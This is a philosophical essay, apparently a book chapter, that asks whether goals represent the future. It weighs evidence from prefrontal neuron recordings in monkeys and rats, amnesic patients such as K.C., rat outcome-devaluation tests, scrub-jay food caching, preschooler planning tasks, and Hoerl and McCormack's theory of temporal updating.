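In *Transient Neuronal Correlations Underlying Goal Selection and Maintenance in Prefrontal Cortex*, Tsujimoto, Genovesio and Wise (2008) tested whether pairs of these neurons had correlated activity. They call the neurons for future goals F cells and those for previous goals P cells. The correlations were stronger when the monkey shifted to a new square than when it stayed with the old one. Paired F cells usually preferred the same square, whereas an F cell and a P cell usually preferred different squares. Tsujimoto and colleagues suggest that if both cells in a pair send signals to the same neurons, their joint activity could help the monkey select a goal, keep it, and turn it into an action.

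A P cell for right and an F cell for left would make a suitable pair for a shift from right to left, although a correlation doesn't show that either cell influences the other. Under the task's rule, the two signals should affect the monkey's next move differently. A record of having looked right should lead the monkey to look right again if the symbol repeats, and elsewhere if it changes. Once right is its next goal, the monkey has already used the symbol, so it should look right in either case. Nora's memory of burning her mouth was like the record of a past goal, since it could lead her to drink her tea cooler or hotter depending on what she wanted.

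### An object seen and an object expected

Rainer, Rao and Miller (1999), in *Prospective Coding for Objects in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, looked for neural activity that changed from representing the past to representing the future within a single trial. Over several months, a monkey learned which of three target pictures went with each of three sample pictures. In each trial, it saw a sample for half a second and then, after a one-second delay, a second picture. If this was the right target, the monkey had to release a metal bar to get apple juice. If not, it had to keep holding the bar until the target appeared. During the one-second delay, the monkey could keep the sample in mind or think ahead to the target.

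The monkeys' errors and reaction times suggest that they recalled the target before the second picture appeared. Two of the samples looked alike, as did two of the targets, and the monkeys confused the similar targets much more than the similar samples. They also released the bar as quickly as in an easier task, in which the target was the same as the sample. If they had waited for the second picture before recalling the target, they should have been slower in the harder task.

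The easier task also showed what the neurons were responding to. Call one of the samples S1 and its target C1. A monkey that has seen S1 in the harder task is waiting for C1, and so is a monkey that has seen C1 in the easier task. A neuron that carries the picture the monkey *saw* should respond differently in the two cases, and a neuron that carries the picture it is *waiting for* should respond alike. Rainer and colleagues concentrated on 87 neurons that distinguished between pictures both while the sample was on the screen and during the delay. By this test, 11 of them carried the awaited picture while the sample was showing, and 26 did so during the delay. The response and the reward were the same on every trial, so they can't explain why activity varied with the target. (Rainer and colleagues warn that sorting neurons into two kinds is somewhat artificial, because they vary along a continuum.)

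C1 is probably not the monkey's goal, since the monkey does nothing to make C1 appear and presumably wants the juice. But the activity need not be a prediction either, because the second picture might be the wrong one. The monkey needs a standard to compare the second picture with. If C2 appears, a prediction of C1 was false, but there is nothing wrong with the standard, and the monkey just keeps hold of the bar. The monkey compares the standard with what it sees, much as a thermostat compares its set point with the temperature, but the monkey does not act to remove the difference. Nora does something similar when she looks for her tea tin on a crowded shelf. She has to know what the tin looks like, but she need not expect to see it next.

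One could test the prediction account by giving a monkey the juice regardless of what it did. If its neurons still carried C1 at the end of the delay, their activity would probably be a prediction of the picture. If they no longer carried C1, their activity would seem to depend on the monkey having a use for the picture.

Whichever it is, the monkey has to recall the awaited picture, C1, from its training, so Rainer and colleagues say that "prospective activity is mnemonic in nature". This fits Plato and Powers's view that memory supplies what we aim at, at least when the object is familiar.

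Neurons sometimes keep representing what a monkey saw instead of switching to what it will need. The review *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* describes an experiment by Takeda and Funahashi (2002) in which monkeys saw a cue and, after a delay, had to look 90 degrees clockwise from it. Of the activity during the delay that favoured a direction, 86% matched where the cue had been and 13% matched where the monkey was about to look. So an animal can apparently reach its goal while most of these neurons represent the cue it uses to work out the goal.

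### Rats and mice

The evidence from rodents is less clear. Stout and Griffin (2020), in *Representations of On-Going Behavior and Future Actions*, point out that in most of the tasks used in these studies, the animal retrieves one location and stores another at the same time. Their own rats did each on a separate run, with a delay between them. This helps, but the rats had to choose whichever arm of a T-shaped maze they had not just visited. "Went left" and "will go right" therefore always occurred together during the delay, so a signal for one is hard to tell from a signal for the other.

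*Divergent Subregional Information Processing in Mouse Prefrontal Cortex During Working Memory* describes a task without this problem. A mouse visited one location, then waited five seconds without being able to predict which location would be rewarded next. Any location signal during the wait could therefore only concern the past. Most of the neurons that encoded the visited location stopped doing so within a second or two, but a small group continued for much longer.

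Evidence for future goals is more mixed. In *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021) found neurons in rats' orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe, that indicated the rat's next destination before it set off and throughout its journey. When the rat was about to go to the wrong place, the neurons indicated that place, so they tracked where the rat was heading rather than where it should have gone. This activity could be either a goal of going there or a prediction that the rat would go there, since both match the destination when a rat goes where it intends to. An experimenter could distinguish the two by carrying the rat somewhere it expected to go but did not want to be.

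Böhm and Lee (2020), in *Canonical goal-selective representations are absent from prefrontal cortex*, had rats travel to several goals from different starting points and by different routes. No single turn or path always led to a given goal, so the rats had to remember the goal itself. Böhm and Lee looked for a memory of the current goal in the rate, order, timing and joint variation of prefrontal neurons' firing, and found none. This raises a doubt about the 2006 experiment. The monkeys always began with their eyes on the centre of the screen, so each square required the same eye movement every time, and some of the F cells might have encoded that movement rather than the square as a goal. Marcos and Genovesio's analysis partly answers this doubt, because 101 of their 143 neurons favoured a square soon after the symbol appeared but not when the eyes moved.

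Goal signals are not always absent from rats' prefrontal cortex. Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, had male rats run the same maze with different sets of goals. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex showed which set was in force, whether the rats were running or still. A similar signal in the hippocampus was largely independent of the one for the rat's position, so the brain can evidently register a change of goals without changing its map of the maze. But these signals distinguish goals by their content, and they don't tell us whether the places lie in the rat's future or past.

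### The strongest signal comes after the act

Calangiu, Kollmorgen and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective and retrospective representations of saccadic movements in primate prefrontal cortex*, asked which events in a task affect prefrontal activity most. They implanted grids of electrodes in three monkeys. On each trial, a monkey moved its eyes to a central point, then to a target that had appeared elsewhere, and then away after its reward. Only the movement to the target could earn the reward. The researchers used a statistical decoder to infer the direction of each movement from the neural activity. With eleven possible directions, random guessing would be correct 9% of the time.

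The decoder's accuracy for the target movement rose when the target appeared, peaked just after the eyes had moved, and was still high when the reward came. A similar signal followed all three movements, but planning-like activity preceded only the one that could earn a reward. The activity barely reflected the monkey's upcoming look away from the target until immediately before it happened.

A monkey often looks back towards the centre after looking at a target, so the late activity might have been a plan for the next movement. Calangiu and colleagues tested this with a decoder trained on activity from before the target movement. When applied to the late activity, it could not predict where the monkey would look next, but other decoders could still identify which way the monkey had just looked. The late activity also didn't mainly reflect eye position, because the direction of the first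 movement could still be decoded afterwards even though that movement always ended at the same central point.

These results support the 2006 study by showing a signal for a past action that is not actually a plan. In one monkey, whose recording grid was further forward, that signal was strong although there was little planning activity. But the results also complicate the 2006 study's picture of separate networks. In some components of the activity, and even in single neurons, what happened before a movement was tightly linked to what happened after it, and Calangiu and colleagues think the link may be hard-wired. The two studies may still be compatible, because the monkeys in 2006 had to remember the previous goal in the next trial to apply the rule, whereas Calangiu's monkeys had no further use for the movement they had just made. The same neurons could follow an action through to its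 end, while others store it for later.

Later work also suggests that whether neurons represent past or future goals depends on the brain region. *Cell types implement multiple coding schemes in distinct prefrontal cortex areas* (Ceccarelli, Ferrucci and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence from monkeys that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, represents choices both before and after the monkey carries them out, while the orbital cortex represents them only afterwards. In Basu's rats, however, orbitofrontal neurons indicated a destination the rat had not yet reached. These findings may not conflict, since rat and monkey brains may not correspond closely enough, but the difference makes it risky to infer from a neuron's location whether it represents the past or the future.

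Activity after an action may do more than record it. *Saccade-related activity in the prefrontal cortex* proposes that this activity could switch off the earlier activity that kept a location in mind during the delay. Sawagashira and Tanaka (2025), in *Neural correlates of memory updating in the primate prefrontal cortex*, found many neurons that were briefly active when a monkey no longer needed to remember a location. If such activity clears the memory, it is partly directive, like the "stop tag" that psychologists have proposed for finished intentions. A signal that lasts until the reward looks more like a record, though it could also clear the memory.

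### From separate cells to past and future contents

We might expect the brain to use separate neurons for previous and next goals whether or not it represents them *as past* and *as future*. An office can keep its unanswered letters in one tray and its answered letters in another. The letters themselves contain no record of whether anyone has replied, so a clerk who mixes up the trays will answer some letters twice and others never. These are the two errors in the conjecture about checking and omission. Similarly, on the function claim, a P cell and an F cell could both have the content *right* and differ only in what causes them to fire and what their firing leads to.

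A defender of future contents can reply that *which* neuron fires is sometimes part of what the brain represents. Touches on the left and right hands can produce the same pattern of firing in different nerves, and we feel them in different places. An F cell might represent the future in the same way, and these recordings don't rule that out. But we interpret the nerves from the hand partly by what the person then does, such as pulling the left hand away. F cells apparently help get the monkey's eyes to a square, which fits the instruction *look right* as well as it fits *I will look right*. Genovesio and colleagues describe the possible confusion as one between "accomplished" and "pending" goals, and a pending goal is one the animal has yet to carry out, whether or not the animal represents the time.

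Researchers also use the words "past" and "future" to sort their trials. In *Cycles of goal silencing and reactivation underlie complex problem-solving*, monkeys selected two targets one after the other. The researchers labeled the target the monkey was not currently selecting "future" on the first trial and "past" on the second. These labels describe the order of events correctly, but the monkey's brain could keep the two targets in order without representing either as past or future.

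Activity can even predict a goal the animal has not adopted yet. Marcos and Genovesio found 42 neurons that favoured a square both soon after the symbol appeared and when the eyes moved. On change trials, their activity began to differ with the coming choice 900 milliseconds before the symbol appeared. The monkey could not have settled on a square by then, because the symbol might have repeated and required it to stay with the old one. The activity may have been a bias that made one choice more likely. A worn die that favours six similarly helps us predict the next throw without representing it. Part of the prediction could also come from memory, because the next goal on a change trial always differs from the previous goal, so a trace of the previous goal rules out one square.

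The best evidence would come from cases in which an animal's goal differs from what is about to happen. In Calangiu's experiment, the movement away from the target earned nothing, and almost no planning activity preceded it, so this activity does not mark whatever the animal is about to do. The reverse case is a goal that the animal has already reached and has to maintain. The 2006 task includes one, because the monkey had to keep its eyes on the square for a second after they got there. Marcos and Genovesio show a neuron that preferred the left-hand square and whose activity declined only once the eyes had arrived. This neuron therefore did not carry the goal for as long as the monkey had it. It may have represented the square as not yet reached, or it may have just helped to start the movement while other neurons kept the eyes in place.

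## Goal pursuit with little or no thought of the future

If some creature pursues goals but cannot represent anything as future, the future-content claim is false of goals in general, even if it is true of Nora's. To show that such a creature exists, we need evidence that it has goals, and that evidence must not presuppose that it thinks about the future. We also need evidence that it *cannot* represent the future, and a poor result on one task about tomorrow is not enough.

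Researchers have asked related questions about people with amnesia, animals and young children. Nobody doubts that people with amnesia have goals, so the only question about them is how much of the future they can still think about.

### Amnesia and tomorrow

The best-known case is K.C., who could no longer recall any event from his own life after a motorcycle accident damaged his hippocampus and several other brain areas. The psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day. K.C. paused for fifteen seconds, said he didn't know, and described his state of mind as "blank". *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports that another amnesic patient, H.M., answered the same question with "whatever is beneficial". Such answers encouraged the idea that people with amnesia are stuck in the present.

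In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) tested five patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, along with ten healthy people of similar age and education. Participants heard a short cue, imagined the scene and described it in as much detail as they could. Seven cues were for ordinary settings with no particular date, such as a beach, a pub or a museum. The other three were for things that might really happen to the participant, such as an event next weekend or a meeting with a friend.

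The researchers scored the richness of each imagined experience from 0 to 60. The patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy participants 45.1. The patients' scenes also tended to consist of disconnected images. On an index of how well the parts of a scene fitted into a single space, the patients averaged 0.1 and the healthy participants 3.7.

Forgetting the task does not seem to explain this, because a reminder stayed in view and the examiner kept checking that the patients knew what they were doing. A lack of ideas does not seem to explain it either, because one patient did no better when the researchers gave him pictures, sounds and smells to work with.

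The patients had trouble imagining both a beach on no particular day and next weekend, so they seem to have lost the ability to build a scene. Thinking about next weekend suffers when it requires a scene, as one would expect if people build remembered and imagined events by the same processes.

Some people with amnesia can still imagine scenes. One of the five patients, P01, did so as well as the healthy participants. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) compares him with Jon, who has had amnesia since early in life. Both men had lost half the volume of their hippocampi, but the remaining tissue was still active during brain scans, which may be why they could imagine more than other patients. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* describes a third case.

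### What K.C. could still think about the future

Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) argue in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* that Tulving's conversation with K.C. gives a misleading picture of him. When they asked K.C. what the future was, he said it was events that hadn't happened yet. He said he could change the future "by doing different things", that he could not change the past, and that a future event would not always be in the future "because time moves on". He also put ten of fifteen events from his life in the right order. He knew nothing about four of the five he misplaced.

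K.C.'s scores on a standard questionnaire about attitudes to time suggest that he had not just learned to say such things without caring about the future. He scored in the lowest percentile for living for present pleasure, and his highest scores were for a positive view of his past and for concern with the future.

His choices pointed the same way. Psychologists measure how much a person values later rewards by offering choices such as $60 now or $100 in four years. A common formula for the results is

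V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the later reward, D is the delay, V is what the reward is worth to her now, and k measures how steeply its value falls. If k is 0.25 per year, $100 in four years is worth $50 now, so she should take the $60. Someone for whom only the present counted would have an enormous k and would take almost any sum now. Someone who paid no attention to time would have a k of zero and would always wait for the larger sum.

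In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011) found that the amnesic patient K.C. discounted later rewards systematically and about as steeply as healthy people do. With rewards of $100 and $2,000 and delays of up to ten years, he chose to wait only when the later sum was large enough. Craver and colleagues report that three other amnesic patients also made normal choices.

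These choices were hypothetical. Patt (2023) compared a hypothetical task with one in which people experienced the delays. Patients with hippocampal damage chose normally in the hypothetical task, but when they had to live through the delays, they kept choosing the delayed reward even as the wait grew longer. This is an impairment, but it is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from people stuck in the present, who should have taken whichever reward came first.

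Imagining the future probably affects the choices of people who can do it. *Cueing the Personal Future to Reduce Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* cites evidence that healthy adults become more patient when they imagine specific future events. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* reports that amnesic patients in another experiment discounted future rewards about as much as healthy people did, but did not become more patient when researchers prompted them to imagine spending the money. *Exploring future thinking processes in intertemporal choice and delay discounting*, a 2026 editorial, describes a review that links difficulty imagining future events with steeper discounting in Alzheimer's disease, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Those conditions change much else about a person, including what she enjoys,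 so it is hard to say how much of the impatience comes from the difficulty imagining the future.

So K.C. lost episodic future thinking, the ability to picture particular events that may happen to him, but he kept his general knowledge of what the future is, his concern for it, and his ability to weigh a later reward against an earlier one. Amnesic patients can also reason about what is not the case. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) found that patients could work out plausible alternatives to complex events about as well as healthy people could.

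This is strong evidence against the idea that having a goal means picturing a future event. The patients in the imagining experiment had the goal of describing a scene and kept at it for trial after trial, though most of them were very poor at imagining scenes. But amnesia does not refute the future-content claim. If K.C. wanted a cup of tea later in the day, he could represent it as still to come without picturing it, much as Nora can know that her neighbour's train leaves at six without picturing the train. (The older view has not disappeared. *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients*, from 2026, again describes severely amnesic people's awareness of past and future as altered. K.C. shows that this can be true of their ability to relive or pre-live events without being true of their understanding of time.)

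### Rats that stop pressing the lever

Animals are more likely to lack any idea of the future, but it is less clear that they have goals. A rat may press a lever because it wants the food that follows, or out of habit, because pressing the lever when it saw it was rewarded in the past. Its behavior looks the same in either case until something changes the value of the food.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used this in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Their procedure, now known as the outcome-devaluation test, had three stages:

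1. Rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also received a second kind that did not depend on pressing.
2. With no lever to press, the rats ate one of the two kinds and then received an injection that made them ill. After a few rounds, they avoided that kind of pellet.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but pressing now produced no pellets at all.

In the last stage, rats with an aversion to the pellets they had worked for pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free ones. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learned by tasting them that pressing was no longer worthwhile.

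A simple habit can't explain the result either. A habit links the sight of the lever to pressing, and nothing in the second stage weakened this link, since the rats never pressed the lever and then fell ill. To press less, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings these pellets, and that these pellets are bad. Psychologists therefore conclude from this test that the rat represents the outcome of its action, and that the value of the outcome controls whether it acts.

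In a follow-up, Adams (1982) found that rats with much longer training kept pressing out of habit even after the pellets had become aversive. Goal-directed action differs from habit in that it still depends on what the outcome is worth. The timing of the outcome does not distinguish them, since pressing had led to pellets a moment later for both the briefly trained and the overtrained rats.

This reasoning requires only that the rat assign pellets a low value and represent a link such as *pressing brings pellets*, which has no date. The rat doesn't have to represent the pellets *as future*. A pellet that pressing brings is always still to come, but it doesn't follow that the rat represents it that way.

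Some evidence also suggests that rats do not work out what they will need. Bernard Balleine (1992) trained hungry rats to work for food and then tested them when they were no longer very hungry. They worked less only if they had already eaten that food in the less hungry state. Otherwise they worked as if the food were still worth as much as before. Rats that predicted how the food would taste on a fuller stomach should have worked less even without that experience. The rats seem to have relied on a value they had learned in the past.

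Still, this shows only that rats failed to predict one thing. On this evidence, rats could have goals without future contents, but we don't yet know that they *cannot* represent the future.

### Tomorrow's breakfast

According to a hypothesis named after the psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler, only humans can act for the sake of a need they do not have now. A hungry cat can wait at a mousehole, but a full cat will not put food aside in anticipation of being hungry tomorrow. Instinctive hoarding doesn't count against the hypothesis, since a squirrel that stores nuts before its first winter cannot be relying on knowledge of winters.

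The hypothesis is narrower than the claim that animals never represent the future. A cat could expect the mouse to come out in a minute and still be unable to plan for a need it doesn't feel. So even if the hypothesis is true, it does not by itself show that any animal lacks all thought of the future.

Some impressive behaviour is also compatible with little or no thought of the future. *Why might animals remember?* describes experiments in which chimpanzees and orangutans picked out a tool that would get them a reward later, in another room. Some of them preferred the tool to an immediate reward. But an ape that picks the tool to get the later reward already wants that reward, so it need not foresee any new need.

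The main evidence against the hypothesis comes from western scrub-jays, which store food and come back for it. In *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (2007), Caroline Raby and colleagues let eight jays learn which of two compartments provided breakfast. Over six days, each bird woke up three times in each compartment and got breakfast in only one of them. In the evenings the birds ate powdered pine nuts, which they could not store. One evening, the experimenters gave them whole pine nuts and a place to store them in each compartment. The jays stored about three times as many nuts in the compartment without breakfast as in the other.

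The jays had not been able to store anything in these compartments before, so they had not learned from the results. But they might have associated the compartment without breakfast with being hungry, and the memory of hunger might have led them to store food there. *Episodic memory in animals?* describes a second experiment that makes this less likely. One compartment now had peanuts in the morning and the other had dog kibble, so the birds never went hungry in either. They tended to store each food in the compartment where it was usually missing.

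This leaves the simpler explanation that jays store more of a food wherever they have found less of it. A jay could do this with a record of which places had been short of peanuts, without thinking about the next morning. Nora's neighbour could similarly stock his cupboards by buying more of whatever he has often run out of.

*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* compared this explanation with planning. The experimenters arranged the birds' past experience so that the two explanations predicted different patterns of storing. In both experiments, the jays spread their food fairly evenly over the available places, which matched neither prediction. This should lower our confidence in both explanations, but it doesn't show that scrub-jays never plan, since these were Eurasian jays and the task was complicated.

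### Storing the food one is tired of

Raby's jays may have had some appetite for pine nuts when they stored them. In a proper test of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, the bird's current need should conflict with its future one. Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Nicola Clayton (2007) arranged this in *Western scrub-jays anticipate future needs independently of their current motivational state*. A jay that has eaten a lot of one food loses interest in it for a while but still wants others, and they used this to create the conflict.

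The table shows two of the conditions for birds that ate pine nuts before storing. For other birds, the foods were swapped.

| Condition | Eats before storing | Wants while storing | Eats before recovering | Will want when recovering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same food both times | Pine nuts | Kibble | Pine nuts | Kibble |
| Different food | Pine nuts | Kibble | Kibble | Pine nuts |

If jays act only for present needs, birds in both conditions should keep storing kibble. On the first round they did, as expected, since they could not yet know what they would eat before recovering their stores. In later rounds, the birds in the second condition shifted from kibble towards pine nuts, which they had just eaten their fill of.

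*Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports that Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis have criticised this interpretation, arguing that the birds did not actually prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. If so, the shift could have come from storing less kibble, which would be easy to explain without foresight. A bird that recovers kibble when it is already full of kibble gets little from it, so storing kibble should become less attractive next time, much as pressing the lever did for the rats.

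A computer model makes this kind of explanation more credible. In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (2023), Johanni Brea, Nicola Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner simulated birds with hunger, a memory for what they had stored, and a tendency to repeat whatever had been rewarded. A version that could not imagine future events reproduced the results of 28 experiments with food-storing birds. Clayton also co-wrote both scrub-jay studies. The model shows that foresight isn't needed to explain the results, though real jays might still have it. *Time in mind*, a recent review, gives the birds more credit, interpreting the evidence on storing as flexible use of memory rather than fixed routines.

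If the jays do foresee tomorrow's hunger, they could represent their goals as future, so they wouldn't be a counterexample to the future-content claim. But their foresight wouldn't support the claim about goals in general. The rats would still pass the devaluation test, and we would have the same reasons to think they have goals.

### Pretzels and water

Young children can answer questions about the future, although it isn't always clear how they understand them. In *Preschoolers' current desires warp their choices for the future* (2006), Cristina Atance and Andrew Meltzoff gave children aged three to five pretzels to eat while they listened to a story, which made them thirsty. As *What will you want tomorrow?* describes, the experimenter then asked some of them whether they wanted water or pretzels right now, and others which they would want tomorrow. Two more groups answered the same questions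 without having eaten any pretzels. These were the usual choices:

| | Right now | Tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty from pretzels | Water | Water |
| Not thirsty | Pretzels | Pretzels |

Most children like pretzels better when they are not thirsty, and there was no reason to expect them to be thirsty the next day. So the thirsty children seem to have chosen for the next day as if they would still be thirsty.

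One possibility is that they did not take in the word "tomorrow". A child who ignored it would give exactly these answers. But adults have difficulty with the task too, and they know what "tomorrow" means. (The evidence from adults is messier than it first looked. In *“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I’ll have water tomorrow*, a partial replication, most adults chose water even when nobody had made them thirsty, and only a few said it was because water was healthier. Their choice of water for tomorrow therefore says little about the effect of thirst.)

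If the children did understand "tomorrow", their goals in the experiment had future content. A thirsty child who asks for water tomorrow has made a choice about a future day, but she is wrong about what she will want then. Adults make a similar mistake when they shop for the week while hungry. The experiment therefore shows that a want about the future can get its strength from a present need, as in the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis about animals.

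Other tasks suggest that preschoolers have some grasp of the future. According to *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Children’s Reasoning about Future Preferences*, three-year-olds use words for the future when they explain what to take on a trip. Slightly older children can choose sunglasses for a visit to a desert, or pick the key that opens a locked box. Some of these tasks may require little thought about the future, because sunglasses go with deserts and keys go with locks regardless of when someone uses them.

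Katherine McColgan and Teresa McCormack tried to remove such shortcuts in *Searching and planning* (2008). In their planning task, a doll was going to follow a fixed route round a toy zoo and would need a camera to photograph one of the animals. The child had to leave the camera at a place that the doll would reach before that animal. This required thinking about the order of future events, and knowing that cameras go with photographs was no help. Five-year-olds could do this, but younger children generally could not.

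Three-year-olds have goals by any ordinary standard, so these results come close to showing that a creature can have goals without representing the future. But a child who can't work out a sequence of future events might still be able to represent a single event as yet to come, which is easier.

### Keeping a model of the present

The philosopher Christoph Hoerl and the psychologist Teresa McCormack propose that animals and infants do not think about the future at all. *Thinking in and about time* (2018) distinguishes two systems for dealing with change. A *temporal updating system* keeps a model of how the world is now and changes it as new information comes in. A *temporal reasoning system* can represent events as happening at different times and work out how they are related. Hoerl and McCormack think that animals have only the updating system, that children start with it and gradually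 acquire the reasoning system, and that adults use both.

Suppose Nora's cat sees her put its food in the left-hand cupboard in the morning and later move it to the right-hand one. With an updating system, the cat's model replaces the old location with the new one. Nora can also think that the food *was* on the left this morning, which requires her to keep both locations and assign them to different times.

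The theory is primarily about how creatures represent time, but it readily allows for goals without future contents. Applied to the devaluation test, it says that the rat's model includes a lever, that the lever yields pellets, and that pellets are good. When the pellets make the rat ill, "good" changes to "bad". The rat doesn't need to record that pellets used to be good or believe that they will taste bad later. The next time it sees the lever, its model no longer gives it a reason to press.

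Scrub-jays could have a model of the same kind, in which one compartment is represented as a place without peanuts. If a bird tends to put peanuts in such places, its stores will help it the next morning, even though its model doesn't represent the next morning. The cat's goal could have the content *I eat*, and the cat could use its model of the kitchen to work out where to go. Like a thermostat's set point, this goal works without specifying a time.

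Animals can respond to time without representing the future, so their sensitivity to time does not refute the theory. A rat that regularly gets food thirty seconds after a tone will become most active at about thirty seconds. A process that builds up after the tone and triggers a response at a certain level would be enough to produce this behavior. An egg timer, for example, rings after three minutes without representing the moment at which it will ring. Similarly, Hoerl and McCormack distinguish two ways of waiting for a better reward, only one of which involves thinking about the future. An animal that waits for more food has therefore not shown that it can represent the food as coming later.

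Explaining apparent planning as the use of a model of the present can be taken too far. If every case is explained this way, it becomes hard to say what an animal would have to do to show that it represents time. The zoo task suggests an answer for children, because the right place to leave the camera depends on the order of coming events, not on the present state of things. A version for animals would have to prevent them from learning the right place through reward, which is difficult because jays and apes need a lot of training.

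### Replies to the theory

Melnikoff and Bargh (2019), in *Problems with the dual-systems approach to temporal cognition*, argue that humans have a single system that becomes capable of representing time. If so, Hoerl and McCormack are wrong to divide the adult mind into two systems. Young children could still have goals that don't represent the future, because such a system was presumably once unable to represent time, and children reach for toys and biscuits long before they can reason about next week.

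Research with young children also gives the theory some support. *From temporal updating to temporal reasoning* (2019) agrees that young children rely on updating, and suggests that they move beyond it as they learn to represent longer sequences of events and their language and memory improve. On this view, there may be no age at which a child suddenly becomes able to think about the future. A two-year-old who knows that her bath comes before her story might represent the order without any general idea of the future.

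*Mental time travel in animals*, a 2024 paper, argues that Hoerl and McCormack's case about animals is more or less persuasive depending on which representations of time one requires for mental time travel and how strict one is about it, but it does not try to refute their case. There is little evidence that animals represent a timeline with a past, a present and a future, but a rat that has learned that pressing brings pellets may represent one thing following another, which is enough on a more liberal view.

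On the liberal view, rats can represent what comes next, but that is not enough to give their goals future content. *Pellets follow pressing* would be equally true of the presses the rat made last week, so it does not place the pellets in the future. For that, the rat would also have to represent them as later than *now*, and the devaluation test provides no evidence that it does.

Kelly, Prabhakar and Khemlani ask whether the representations that people build when they update differ from those they use when they reason about time. The answer matters for adult goals too. When Nora keeps her cup level on the way to the table, she may use only a model of the present, and her cat may use only such a model when it pursues its own goals. When she turns down a dental appointment because it clashes with Tuesday's tea, she has to reason about times. Suppose both activities use the same kind of representation.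 Then she reasons about Tuesday's tea by adding a date and some beliefs about what else happens that day, and a much simpler creature might have the representation she adds them to.
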